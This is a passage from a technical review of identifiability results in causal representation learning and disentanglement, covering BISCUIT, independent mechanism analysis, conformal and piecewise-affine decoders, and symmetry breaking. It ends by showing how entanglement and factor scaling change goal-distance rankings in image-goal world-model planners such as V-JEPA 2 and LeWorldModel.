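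The researchers tested BISCUIT on three simulated data sets. In the simplest, a robot arm touched coloured tiles controlled by six or nine factors, and BISCUIT recovered the factors accurately even with the minimum number of actions. In CausalWorld, a robot with three fingers touches a cube. The factors include the cube's motion, the colours of the fingertips and the friction of several surfaces, which is shown as colour in the images. iTHOR is a simulated kitchen with 18 factors, such as the position of a plate and whether the microwave is on. There the agent took random valid actions, each recorded as the location of a click on an object in the image.

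The table compares BISCUIT with the iVAE and two other methods that can use a record of actions, LEAP and DMS. "Own" is the average R² between each factor and the coordinate assigned to it, ideally 1. "Other" is the average of the highest R² between each factor and any other coordinate, ideally 0.

| Method | CausalWorld, own | CausalWorld, other | iTHOR, own | iTHOR, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
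| iVAE | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| LEAP | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| DMS | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| BISCUIT | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.15 |

The comparison on CausalWorld somewhat overstates BISCUIT's advantage. The other methods failed to reproduce the robot and the cube in their images at all, a problem BISCUIT avoided by training its image autoencoder separately. Lippe and colleagues say more tuning might have helped the other methods. On iTHOR, those methods mostly reproduced the images well but still mixed the factors.

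The researchers also combined parts of the codes for two kitchen images to produce an image of a raw egg with the stove on. This never happens in the simulator, where turning on the stove cooks the egg instantly. BISCUIT had therefore separated the state of the egg from the state of the stove, although the stove affects the egg.

In CausalWorld, the cube's position, speed and rotation always respond to the same touches, so the researchers scored them as a single factor with several dimensions. BISCUIT's score of 0.97 therefore does not measure whether it separated these three properties from each other. In the kitchen, BISCUIT failed to separate the positions of the egg and the plate. Lippe and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlation between the positions, since the two objects cannot overlap and the agent can pick up only one at a time. The condition on interaction patterns may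 also fail here, because an agent holding the egg cannot pick up the plate.

### When nobody controls the changes

Most environments do not come from careful experiments on one factor at a time. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) allow interventions that are soft, affect several factors at once and have unknown targets. They prove that, for interventions on single factors, knowing which environments form pairs amounts to knowing the targets, apart from the factors' names, so they object to requiring this knowledge.

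The method allows any smooth, invertible decoder, but each factor must equal a function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise, whose size may also depend on the causes. The mechanisms must change in sufficiently varied ways, and they cannot all be linear in every environment. The method uses third derivatives of the log density, which can reveal the direction of causation when second derivatives cannot. Under these assumptions, the data determine the entire causal graph.

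The factors remain partly mixed. Each coordinate may depend on its own factor and on that factor's *surrounding parents*, the direct causes of the factor that also directly cause all of its effects. If the cup's position causes the lamp's brightness and brightness causes nothing else, position counts as a surrounding parent because brightness has no effects to check. The first coordinate is then a function of position alone, but the second may be any mixture of brightness and position, much as with soft interventions and a linear decoder. If the scene also includes a camera whose exposure responds only to the lamp, position is no longer a surrounding parent of brightness, because the cup does not directly affect exposure. Brightness can then be recovered up to rescaling, but exposure may be mixed with brightness.

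This generality requires more data. By Ng and colleagues' formula, the cup and the lamp need at least eight environments, and the chain from cup to lamp to exposure needs at least 14. They simulated recovery only with three factors, and the results showed the expected pattern of mixing. In a later revision, they withdrew a claim that their result was stronger than an earlier one by Jin and Syrgkanis, which recovers the factors to the same degree but requires paired interventions on single factors.

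Much of the difficulty lies in finding the factors, not in working out which causes which. Montagna (2025) studied the case where the causal variables are already observed in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*. If the noise is Gaussian and its variance changes enough between environments, two extra environments suffice to determine the causal graph, however many variables there are. Nonlinear ICA, by contrast, usually needs more environments as factors are added.

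### How finely actions divide the world

Actions are a less arbitrary basis for separating factors than a list of augmentations. In a room with a lamp and a cup, anyone can use the dimmer to test whether the lamp can change while the cup stays still, but nothing about the room determines whether an engineer should include a colour filter in the list. The factors also don't have to be independent, since a perfect intervention can break the dependence between a cause and its effect.

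The available actions still limit what the learner can separate. If nobody ever touches the lamp, its brightness may stay mixed with other factors, even if it matters to someone's goal. If one switch controls two bulbs, a robot that can only press the switch has no reason to represent the bulbs separately, but an electrician who can unscrew one of them does. Paired images have the same limit when an employee always moves the cup and resets the lamp together.

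Actions can also determine the axes. Suppose one robot pushes a cup parallel to the edges of a table and another pushes it along the diagonals. The first can change the cup's distance from one edge without changing its distance from the adjacent edge, so those distances are its factors. For the second robot, the factors are the positions along the two diagonals. Even if both robots photographed the cup in the same places, each would learn a code that is disentangled for its own movements but entangled for the other's.

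## Restricting the decoder, 2021 to 2026

Time stamps, image pairs and interventions all give the learner more than single unlabelled photographs. The alternative is to keep using such photographs but limit which decoders the learner may consider. In the 2019 proof, a rival account of the photographs can use any decoder. If the learner considers only decoders of a certain kind, and no rival's decoder is of that kind, unlabelled photographs can determine the factors. This is consistent with the theorem, because the restriction is the kind of inductive bias that the theorem shows is necessary. The restriction leads to the right factors only if the real room and camera satisfy it too.

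### Perpendicular effects

The directions in which small changes in each factor move the image are the columns of the decoder's *Jacobian*, the matrix J of its partial derivatives. Gresele and colleagues proposed *independent mechanism analysis* (IMA), which assumes independent factors and requires the columns to be perpendicular at every point. As a formula, for as many measurements as factors,

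log |det J(z)| = Σᵢ log ‖∂g/∂zᵢ(z)‖.

The left side is the log volume of the small slanted box that the columns span, and the right side is the log volume of a rectangular box with the same edge lengths. The two are equal only if the columns are perpendicular. The right side minus the left, averaged over the factors' values, is the *IMA contrast*, which is never negative. With two factors, the difference at each point is −ln sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two columns.

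The motivation comes from the example of several people speaking in a room full of microphones. The speakers do not choose their positions to suit one another, so one speaker's effect on the recordings is not tuned to another's. A second motivation is that directions picked independently at random in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

Suppose two sensors read p + b and p − b, where the cup's position p and the lamp's brightness b are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true columns, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, so the contrast is zero. For the rival factors in the 2019 theorem's worked example, the columns at p = 0.9 and b = 0.5 meet at 49 degrees, giving a contrast of 0.29. For the Darmois code made of total and share, the columns at p = 0.6 and b = 0.2 meet at 63 degrees, giving a contrast of 0.11. A learner that requires a contrast of zero would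 reject both rivals.

Gresele and colleagues proved that every Darmois code has a positive contrast if the measurements depend on each other. They proved the same for maps of the 2019 kind if the true decoder preserves angles and the rotation does more than exchange the non-Gaussian factors with other factors. When they learned Darmois codes for 1,000 random mixing functions, the contrast was clearly positive every time. Penalizing the contrast during training brought the learned codes closer to the true factors.

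Other rivals remain, and Ghosh and colleagues describe IMA as only a first step towards an identifiability result. For a round cup seen from above, the distances from two adjacent edges of the table have perpendicular effects, but so do the cup's distance and direction from the centre. If the cup's positions form a round Gaussian cloud around the centre, the two quantities in each pair are also independent, so neither perpendicularity nor independence can distinguish the pairs.

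### Preserving angles or volumes

In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) determined to what extent three restrictions on the decoder make independent factors identifiable.

| Decoder | Condition on the Jacobian | What unlabelled data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | Columns perpendicular and, at each point, equally long | The factors, up to order, sign, shift and one common scale |
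| Orthogonal | Columns perpendicular | Enough to exclude gradual local changes; the rest is open |
| Volume-preserving | Determinant of 1 | Not the factors, even for someone who knows their distribution |

The conformal result requires at most one Gaussian factor and mild conditions on the densities. With two factors, the main theorem covers factors that stay within bounded intervals.

The guarantee is weaker for orthogonal decoders, which are the ones IMA allows. If we know the decoder near the extremes of the factors' ranges, we cannot gradually deform it in between while keeping both the distribution of images and the perpendicular columns. Other decoders that meet these conditions may still exist, but no gradual deformation leads to them. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that typical cases are fully identifiable and leave the precise statement to later work.

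Volume preservation fails because it constrains the decoder too little. With three factors, it imposes one equation on the Jacobian at each point, while conformality imposes five. Buchholz and colleagues compare volume-preserving decoders to a fluid, which one can stir without changing its volume, and conformal decoders to a solid, which one can only turn and shift.

The conformal result is unusual because it fixes relative distances, leaving only one common scale free. For example, if the lamp multiplies every pixel and the table is plain, the decoder for the cup and the lamp is conformal once we measure brightness by its logarithm and choose a unit for position that makes a small step in either factor change the pixels by the same amount. The theorem would then set the weight of brightness relative to position by their effects on the camera image, which need not match what either robot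 needs. If each factor can have its own scale, as in a corollary by Buchholz and colleagues, the theorem no longer fixes these weights.

### A claim that needed repair

Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, claimed a result that needed much weaker restrictions on the decoder. It relied on *independent support*, which means that every combination of the coordinates' possible values can occur. The cup's position and the lamp's brightness have independent support if every position can occur at every brightness, even if some combinations are rare. They claimed that, among codes that carry the same information and have a bounded range, a code with independent support is unique up to reordering the coordinates and rescaling each one. This would have made the factors identifiable from unlabelled images, even when they depend on each other.

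Ghosh and colleagues disproved the claim with the rotation inside a disc that Hyvärinen and Pajunen had used. Let p and b be spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1. The rotation leaves every point more than 0.9 from the centre where it is, and turns a point at distance r < 0.9 through 3.6(r − 0.9) radians. At p = 0.5 and b = 0, the new code is (0.07, −0.50). Sliding the cup to p = 0.8 changes the code to (0.75, −0.28), so both coordinates change although the lamp has not. The new code is therefore entangled, yet it meets every condition of the claim because it fills the same square, is continuous and loses no information.

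Ghosh and colleagues did not claim that the construction was new. Wang and Jordan acknowledged the problem and in February 2022 posted a revision that added an assumption about how two alternative codes relate to each other. Ghosh and colleagues replied that the conditions in identifiability results usually apply to the process that generates the data, and that it was unclear what the new assumption meant for that process or how to test it.

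*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* later combined the same idea with perpendicular columns. It claims that orthogonal decoders are identifiable in general, and that the factors may be dependent as long as every combination of their values can occur. The paper presents this as a challenge to the impossibility result but acknowledges that its assumption "shifts the inductive bias" from the factors' distribution to their effects.

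The 2026 paper makes other assumptions about the decoder besides perpendicular columns. Buchholz and colleagues had pointed out that a decoder can turn uniform factors into Gaussian measurements one coordinate at a time, and that any rotation of those measurements then gives another orthogonal decoder. The 2026 paper excludes this case by requiring the decoder to stay smooth and reversible up to the extremes of each factor. It also restricts how the directions of any two permitted decoders may differ. This is another condition on pairs of models, so Ghosh and colleagues' objection seems to apply here too.

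The requirement that all combinations occur can also determine the axes. On a square table, a cup's distances from two adjacent edges can take any combination of values, but its positions along the two diagonals cannot. The requirement therefore favours axes parallel to the edges, even for a robot that pushes cups diagonally.

The paper's experiments suggest that perpendicular effects matter. In tests of 720 models on artificial data that met the paper's conditions, penalising non-perpendicular columns greatly improved recovery. The researchers also replaced the separate noise in a β-VAE's encoder with a more flexible distribution, which removes the pressure towards perpendicular effects but not towards independence. The mutual information gap fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on Shapes3D. This agrees with Rolínek and colleagues' explanation of why VAEs succeed on such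 images.

### Flat pieces and clusters

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* restricts both the decoder and the distribution of the factors. The decoder must be *piecewise affine*, meaning that the space of factors divides into regions and the decoder is a linear map plus a constant within each region. Many neural networks are piecewise affine because they combine linear maps with ReLU, the function max(0, x). The factors must follow a *Gaussian mixture*, a combination of several Gaussian clusters. They do not have to be independent, and the result does not require knowing the number of clusters or which cluster each photograph belongs to.

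The argument starts with a small region of images:

1. Suppose that only one piece of the decoder, x = Az + c, produces the images in this region. An affine map turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian, so the density of images there has the formula of a Gaussian mixture.
2. The density of a Gaussian mixture is an analytic function, which means that its values in any small region determine it everywhere.
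3. The region therefore reveals the whole distribution of the factors, apart from the unknown A and c.

The map in the 2019 theorem generally bends straight lines, so the rival decoder is not made of flat pieces and is outside the learner's search space.

Each further assumption lets the data determine more. If some region of images has only one possible code per image, and almost no image has infinitely many, the data determine the factors' distribution up to an affine map. If the decoder is also continuous and never maps two codes to the same image, the data also determine the decoder up to an affine map. To separate the factors, the theorem also requires that they be independent within each cluster and that, between some two clusters, each factor's variance change by a different ratio. The morning and afternoon photographs that ruled out the rotation for the identifiable VAE meet the variance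 condition, because the variance of p differs between them by a factor of 4 and the variance of b is the same. The data then leave open only the order of the factors and the scale and zero point of each, even though the learner no longer receives the time of each photograph.

The restrictions on the decoder and on the distribution of factors are both necessary. Any two Gaussian mixtures can produce the same images if the decoder is arbitrary, and two quite different piecewise-affine decoders can do so if the distribution of factors is arbitrary. If the mixture has only one cluster, as in an ordinary VAE, a rotation of the factors remains undetermined. According to the paper, its results are compatible with the Darmois construction because restricting the form of the decoder provides an inductive bias.

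### Symmetry breaking

Wu extends this approach to decoders that may be discontinuous and may map several codes to the same image. Wu defines a *symmetry* as an affine map that leaves the distribution of the factors unchanged. Factor analysis cannot recover its factors because every rotation is a symmetry of a round Gaussian distribution. *Symmetry breaking* means making assumptions under which the identity map is the only symmetry. Under these assumptions, any two models that produce the same images must agree, except for one affine change of code.

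An example from the earlier paper shows what can go wrong when several codes produce the same image. It has a single factor z, a decoder |z|, and three equally large clusters centred at −2, −1 and 3. Moving the middle cluster from −1 to 1 leaves the distribution of |z| unchanged, although no affine map turns one set of clusters into the other. The decoder's two pieces, z and −z, both produce values from zero upward, so no range of values comes from only one piece. If 1 − z replaces −z, only the first piece produces values between 0 and 1, and the density in that interval determines the clusters.

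Wu states three conditions, which he calls contrasts:

- *Interaction contrast.* Each piece of the decoder turns each cluster into a Gaussian in image space, and all these Gaussians must be different. Under |z|, a cluster centred at zero violates this condition, because both pieces turn it into the same Gaussian.
- *Mechanism contrast.* At some boundary in image space, exactly one piece of the decoder stops producing images, or exactly one starts. Comparing the density on the two sides isolates the Gaussians that come from this piece. To recover the whole decoder, every piece needs such a boundary.
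- *Domain contrast.* The mixture has no symmetry except the map that changes nothing. Suppose that the clusters of cup positions mirror each other about the middle of the table, and that the decoder has a separate piece for positions near the middle. A rival could mirror only those positions, and the photographs would have the same distribution.

The first condition and a single boundary of the required kind determine the distribution of the factors up to an affine map. All three conditions together determine the decoder up to the same map. If several codes could have produced an image, the data determine the probability of each code up to this map. The data identify a single code only if different codes always give different images.

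Two unlabelled clusters can be enough to satisfy the domain contrast. In the morning and afternoon example, the contrast holds if average position and brightness both change between the two. The learner's model has to satisfy only the interaction contrast, because the other conditions apply to the true process. Wu shows that the domain contrast and the single boundary are necessary for this class of models, but leaves open whether the interaction contrast is also necessary.

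An affine map can still turn (p, b) into (p + b, 10b), which mixes the factors and changes their weights. A condition on the clusters' variances removes the mixing, but leaves (p, 10b) as acceptable as (p, b). This condition includes independence of the factors within each cluster. So even the strongest of these results does not determine how much brightness should count in the distance between two codes.

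Wu's theorem allows several codes per image, but it assumes as many measurements as factors, so unlike the earlier theorem, it does not cover a million pixels produced by two factors. Wu proves that randomly chosen clusters and decoder pieces satisfy all the conditions with probability one, but for continuous decoders, such as ordinary ReLU networks, part of this is only a conjecture.

Both theorems assume that the learner knows the distribution of images exactly. This assumption matters because a decoder with enough flat pieces can approximate almost any smooth function, including the rival decoder from the 2019 theorem, and the approximation would fit any finite set of photographs almost as well as the true decoder. Wu therefore proves a separate stability result for models of limited complexity that satisfy the conditions by a fixed margin. Within this class, models with nearly the same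 distribution of images have nearly the same decoder, up to a rotation or reflection of suitably scaled factors. The result gives no rate. In a simple example, as the margin of the domain contrast fell from 0.64 to 0.02, the number of samples needed to tell the true decoder from a competitor rose from 29 to 29,211.

### Which pixels each factor changes

Other recent theorems make no assumption about how the factors are distributed. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define separate factors by their effects on the measurements. Under their strictest criterion, no two factors may affect the same pixel. A looser criterion allows the sets of affected pixels to overlap, provided that neither contains the other. The theorem for the looser criterion also requires the learner to prefer decoders with few non-zero effects, and it needs a further condition on how the true and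 learned effects correspond. Both criteria suit scenes made of separate objects, but the lamp and cup factors fail both because the lamp changes every pixel that the cup changes.

Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, allow every factor to affect every measurement but require the effects to vary widely. Each factor must dominate at least two measurements, one that it raises and one that it lowers, so there must be at least twice as many measurements as factors. A lamp that only brightens pixels does not meet this condition. Training maximises the volume spanned by the columns of the Jacobian while limiting the total influence on each measurement. They tested the method on synthetic data and on measurements of gene activity in single cells.

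### What photographs satisfy

Two simple scenes show how much these restrictions differ in what they allow. In the first, a cup slides across a plain table, and a lamp's brightness scales every pixel value. In the second, two lamps light overlapping parts of the table, and each also lights a part that the other does not reach. In both scenes, pixel values are proportional to the light.

| Condition on the decoder | Cup and lamp | Two lamps |
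|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular effects | holds | fails |
| No shared pixels | fails | fails |
| Overlap without containment | fails | holds |
| Diverse influence | fails | fails |
| Piecewise affine | fails | holds |

In the second scene, light from the two lamps adds up, so the decoder is affine. But both lamps only brighten pixels, so their effects cannot be perpendicular where they overlap. In the first scene, the decoder multiplies brightness by a function of position, which no finite number of affine pieces can reproduce exactly. An ordinary room could contain a cup and two lamps, but no condition in the table holds for both scenes.

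A restriction may still help when it holds only approximately. Sliwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning*, mixed five factors with random neural networks of 2 to 20 layers. The factors' effects were further from perpendicular in deeper networks. Up to about 10 to 12 layers, the true decoder usually still had a lower IMA contrast than a Darmois code. Penalising the contrast improved recovery most clearly in networks of up to about ten layers, and ordinary penalties on weight size did not have the same benefit. But these networks started from orthogonal weight matrices, which favours IMA. The true and false solutions were harder to tell apart when the weights were drawn from a uniform distribution.

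The evidence from real images mostly concerns whether repeated training runs agree. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* reports training a VAE with clustered factors ten times on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The codes from different runs had a mean correlation coefficient of about 0.7 on a strict version of the measure and 0.91 to 0.94 on a weaker one. The paper also cites earlier experiments on photographs of house numbers and everyday objects. Agreement between runs shows that training is stable, but not that it finds the true factors, since every run could make the same mistake. The paper cautions that researchers chose piecewise-affine networks as convenient estimators, and that real processes may not have this form.

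Checking the conditions directly requires known factors. With photographs of a robot arm, for instance, a researcher could change one factor at a time, subtract the images, and measure the angle between the differences. Zietlow and colleagues' altered images are an indirect test, which the leading VAE methods failed.

When a condition fails, training still produces a code, and the code may fit the photographs perfectly. For example, if two lamps have independent Gaussian brightness, a learner restricted to perpendicular effects will learn the sum and difference of the two brightnesses, just as a linear VAE does with the sensors that read 2p + b and p + 2b. Wu suggests checking some of the conditions on the trained model, but adds that no training objective can make up for a condition the true process doesn't meet, so the check has to begin with knowledge of how the data arose.

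## What follows for goals given as images

Most of the results so far do not determine the scale of each factor, and some leave the factors mixed. For an agent that pursues a goal image, either problem can change which of two outcomes is closer to the goal.

### How agents use goal images

In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, researchers trained a VAE on images that a robot had collected by acting at random. They then trained the robot by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, in this case minus the goal distance. The robot practised on goals picked at random from the VAE's prior. As it improved, it reached states unlike any in the VAE's training images. The VAE could give these states arbitrary codes, so the researchers kept training it with the new images. The reward for a given outcome therefore depended partly on where the robot had already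 been.

Most later systems instead plan with a *world model*, which predicts the code that will follow each action, and a search procedure, usually the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). CEM samples many sequences of actions, predicts the final code for each, keeps the sequences whose final codes are nearest the code of the goal image, and samples new sequences similar to those. After several rounds, the robot carries out the start of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

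Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, planned in this way with DINOv2, an existing image encoder they left unchanged. They argued that a general world model needs an encoder that does not depend on the task. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) pairs a video encoder, also left unchanged after its initial training, with a world model trained on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, instead trained a small encoder and world model together, with a penalty that pushes the codes towards a round Gaussian. *RoboJEPA* (2026) also plans in V-JEPA features, and the engineer sets the distance and gives each camera view a weight.

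| System | Encoder | Goal distance |
|---|---|---|
| *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* | VAE trained on the robot's own images | Euclidean |
| Zhou and colleagues | DINOv2, trained beforehand | Squared Euclidean |
| *V-JEPA 2* | Video encoder, trained beforehand | L1, the sum of the absolute differences |
| Maes and colleagues | Trained together with the world model | Squared Euclidean |
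| *RoboJEPA* | V-JEPA | Set by the engineer, with a weight for each view |

Squaring a distance does not change which of two outcomes is nearer. Replacing Euclidean distance with L1 can.

Goal distances of this kind can work well. *V-JEPA 2* tested its system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. The arm always reached the position shown in a picture, and it picked up and placed a cup in 80 per cent of trials and a box in 65 per cent. Octo, a system trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, succeeded in 15 per cent of trials with the cup and 10 per cent with the box. Each task had only ten trials per laboratory, but the gap is large.

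The longer tasks needed more than one picture, though. The researchers supplied three: the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The system switched between them after fixed numbers of steps. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) also supplies up to two goals in succession, each shown from three viewpoints. Someone therefore has to choose the intermediate goals as well as the final one.

### The inference in three steps

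These systems suggest an inference about goal images in general:

1. An agent with a goal image ranks possible outcomes by their goal distance.
2. The distribution of the training images does not determine this ranking.
3. Something other than that distribution therefore determines it.

The first step describes the planners accurately. CEM ranks its candidates only by the distance between codes, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out.

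The ranking matters less, however, if the agent can reach the goal exactly. An encoder that keeps every factor gives different codes to different states, so only the goal state has a goal distance of zero. Every such encoder therefore ranks the goal state first, and the rankings can differ only among outcomes that fall short of it. Planners have to choose among such outcomes most of the time. In the experiments with *V-JEPA 2*, a single action could move the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres, so the robot often had to choose between positions that were all some way from the goal.

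The second step is a mathematical claim. To prove it for a given kind of factor, we need two codes that fit the same images equally well but rank two outcomes differently.

### Uniform factors: the theorem's map reverses a ranking

Suppose the cup's position p and the lamp's brightness b are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The goal photograph shows both at 0.5. Two agents can each bring about one of two outcomes. In outcome X, the cup is 0.4 too far along the table and the lamp has the right brightness. In outcome Y, the cup is 0.279 too far along and the lamp is 0.347 too dim. The first agent uses the code (p, b), and the second uses the entangled code f(p, b), where f is the map from the worked example of the 2019 theorem.

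| Picture | Code (p, b) | Goal distance | Code f(p, b) | Goal distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| X | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.400 | (0.779, 0.153) | 0.446 |
| Y | (0.779, 0.153) | 0.446 | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.400 |

The map keeps the goal fixed and swaps the other two points, so the first agent prefers X and the second prefers Y. Since both codes fit the photographs equally well, the second step of the inference is true here, and more photographs of the same kind could not show which agent's ranking is right.

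Locatello and colleagues did not discuss goal distances, but the map in their theorem must change some distances for almost any factors the theorem covers. A map that preserves every distance can only rotate, reflect or shift the factors. By the result behind linear ICA, independent factors can stay independent after a rotation that mixes all of them only if they are Gaussian, and their distribution stays the same only if they also have equal variances.

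A real encoder doesn't have to learn f. If training favours (p, b) instead, an inductive bias has determined the ranking, as stated in the third step of the inference.

### Gaussian factors: the theorem's map changes nothing

If position and brightness are independent standard Gaussians, the percentile steps in f cancel, leaving only multiplication by the orthogonal matrix. This rotates or reflects the codes, so the Euclidean distance between any two of them stays the same. Every outcome therefore keeps its place in the ranking, even though each coordinate of the new code mixes position and brightness. The inference from the theorem fails for these factors, because an entangled code can serve a goal-seeking agent exactly as well as a disentangled one.

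Klindt and colleagues prove a more general result about planning. If the code is a rotation or reflection of the true factors, and the cost of a state does not change when the factors are rotated, then planning with codes gives the same actions, at the same total cost, as planning with the factors. Read literally, the condition on cost covers only costs that depend on a state's distance from the origin. The result extends to goal images because the encoder rotates the goal along with every other state.

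They tested this on the two-joint arm from their experiments with film frames. Plans made with the encoder trained on random Gaussian poses followed nearly straight paths in the joint angles. Over 30 random pairs of start and goal, their cost was statistically indistinguishable from that of plans made with the true angles. Plans made with the encoder trained on the arm's ordinary movements were more roundabout.

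*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) calls the condition on costs a strong one. Among squared distances, the theorem covers only those that give every factor the same weight when each is measured in standard deviations. If someone wants the cup in its place and does not care about the lamp, the cost is the squared error in p alone, and rotating the factors changes it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the ordinary goal distance will work for this person.

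The result also depends on using Euclidean distance. Suppose one outcome has an error of 1.2 in position and none in brightness, while another has errors of 0.6 and −0.8. Their L1 distances from the goal are 1.2 and 1.4. The matrix from the theorem's example turns these errors into (0.72, −0.96) and (1, 0), with L1 distances of 1.68 and 1, so the ranking reverses. An agent that used the L1 distance of *V-JEPA 2* could therefore prefer the other outcome if its code were rotated, even with standard Gaussian factors.

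Unequal variances have a similar effect. If brightness has twice the standard deviation of position, the theorem's map has to rescale the factors before and after the rotation, so it no longer preserves Euclidean distance. An error of 1 in position alone then becomes 1.71, while an error of 1.2 in brightness alone becomes 0.87.

### A twist that preserves the Gaussian

Standard Gaussian factors also keep their distribution under a twist like the one Ghosh and colleagues applied inside a disc. With position on one axis and brightness on the other, each measured from its average, the twist turns every point about the origin by an angle of π(r − 1), where r is the point's distance from the origin.

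Let the goal be (1, 0). Since r = 1 there, the rotation angle is zero and the goal stays in place. The outcome (2, 0), where the cup has gone 1 unit too far, makes a half turn to (−2, 0), so its distance from the goal rises from 1 to 3. The outcome (−1, 0), where the cup is 2 units short, also lies on the circle r = 1, so it doesn't move and its distance stays 2. Of these two outcomes, (2, 0) is therefore closer to the goal in the untwisted code but farther from it in the twisted one. This shows that the second step of the inference also holds for Gaussian factors, although the theorem's own map does not show it.

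The twist can even reward movement in the wrong direction. At (3, 0) the angle is a full turn, so the twist leaves the point at (3, 0), a distance of 2 from the goal. Pushing the cup from 2 to 3 therefore moves it away from its goal position but reduces the goal distance from 3 to 2.

Something comparable happens in trained models. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a simulated task in which a dot moves between two rooms through a doorway. Pairs of positions less than 20 units apart had codes about 15.9 apart on average. The average distance between codes rose to 20.7 for positions 100 to 120 units apart, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150 units. Of 37 failed attempts to reach distant goals, 26 ended farther from the goal than they had started. Singh does not explain why the distances between codes follow this pattern, and there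 is no reason to think this particular twist is the cause.

In one of their simulations, Klindt and colleagues used almost the same map as the decoder, a rotation by πr. It gives the same distances because it differs from the twist above only by a half turn of the whole plane. A Gaussian constraint alone could not rule out this twist, but training on related pairs undid it, apart from a rotation or reflection. Under their assumptions, paired images therefore determine the Euclidean ranking, provided that each factor is measured in standard deviations. The pairs and the assumption that the factors are Gaussian are together the "something other" of the third step.

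### Disentangled factors: the scale is still open

Now suppose the encoder returns position and brightness in separate coordinates, with no mixing. One outcome has errors of 0.4 in position and 0 in brightness. The other has errors of 0.1 in position and 0.2 in brightness.

| Code | Errors (0.4, 0) | Errors (0.1, 0.2) | Nearer the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p, b) | 0.400 | 0.224 | The second |
| (p, 3b) | 0.400 | 0.608 | The first |

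The ranking changes once the multiplier for brightness exceeds about 1.94. Both codes are perfectly disentangled, and most identifiability theorems treat them as the same solution, but this indeterminacy is not harmless for a goal-seeking agent by Xi and Bloem-Reddy's test.

Some theorems guarantee even less, since they recover each factor only up to an arbitrary increasing function. A single factor is then enough to change which of two states is closer to the goal. If the goal is a cup at p = 1, a cup at 1.8 is 0.8 away and a cup at 0 is 1 away. If the encoder returns p³ instead of p, those distances become 4.83 and 1, so the cup at 0 is now the closer one.

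Engineers often fix the scale by *standardising*, which means dividing each factor by its standard deviation in the training images. Some theory assumes this scaling. *DSReg*, for example, gives every factor a variance of one, so it aims to recover each factor up to its name and sign, with no ambiguity of scale. But, as with LeJEPA's Gaussian constraint, the training images then determine each factor's weight in the distance. If position and brightness both have a standard deviation of 0.3 in the photographs, the two outcomes in the table are at standardised distances of 1.33 and 0.75 from the goal, so the second is nearer. If the photographer hardly touched the lamp, so that brightness had a standard deviation of 0.1, the same outcomes are at distances of 1.33 and 2.03 from the same goal, so the first is nearer.

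In this one respect the images do determine the ranking, but only after someone has decided to standardise and has collected a particular set of images. Standardising makes a factor count for more the less it varied in those images. That may suit a factory where any unusual reading is a warning, but not a robot that places cups in a room where the lamp happened to stay the same.

*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) measures how much different parts of the scene affect the code in a LeWorldModel trained on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block. The researchers re-rendered each of 4,000 scenes with one thing changed, either the agent's position, the block's position or the block's angle, and measured how far the code moved. Relative to the errors that the task's success test tolerates, the block's position had about three to four times as much influence as the agent's. The two would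 have had equal influence if the goal distance weighed errors as the success test does.

The weights also depended on the size of the error. As the block moved, the distance between codes levelled off at a shift of about 16 to 32 pixels, when it was close to the typical distance between the codes of unrelated scenes. The researchers argue that this is why Hu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.13 between code distances and differences in state on this task. Most randomly chosen pairs of scenes are so far apart that the distance between their codes hardly varies. Near the goal, code distance is a much better guide to differences in state than that correlation suggests.

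### Discarded factors have weight zero

If the code keeps its factors separate, one formula covers both what an encoder discards and how it weighs the rest:

d² = w_p (Δp)² + w_b (Δb)²,

where Δp and Δb are the errors in position and brightness. The weights w_p and w_b are 1 and 1 for the code (p, b), 1 and 9 for (p, 3b), and 1 and 0 for the code (p). An encoder trained to ignore brightness, for instance by means of random brightening, is the limiting case of one that gives brightness less and less weight.

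If the encoder gives brightness a weight of zero, outcomes that differ only in brightness are equally far from the goal. A robot that switches off the lamp on its way to the cup is as close to the goal as one that leaves the lamp alone, and nobody can use a goal image to request a brighter room. If the weight is small but not zero, an engineer who discovers that brightness matters can multiply the brightness coordinate by a large number. With a weight of zero, multiplying has no effect, so the engineer has to retrain the encoder or add another sensor.

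Researchers sometimes set weights to zero on purpose. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) leaves the encoder and world model unchanged, but projects their codes onto a smaller set of directions before measuring distance. The projection is meant to keep the directions that reflect task-relevant dynamics. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) compares scene and surface features with those of the goal, and leaves the robot's own predicted state out of the distance. Two plans that place an object equally well then score the same, whatever the arm's final pose. This seems reasonable for placing objects, but it would be a mistake if the arm had to finish clear of a door.

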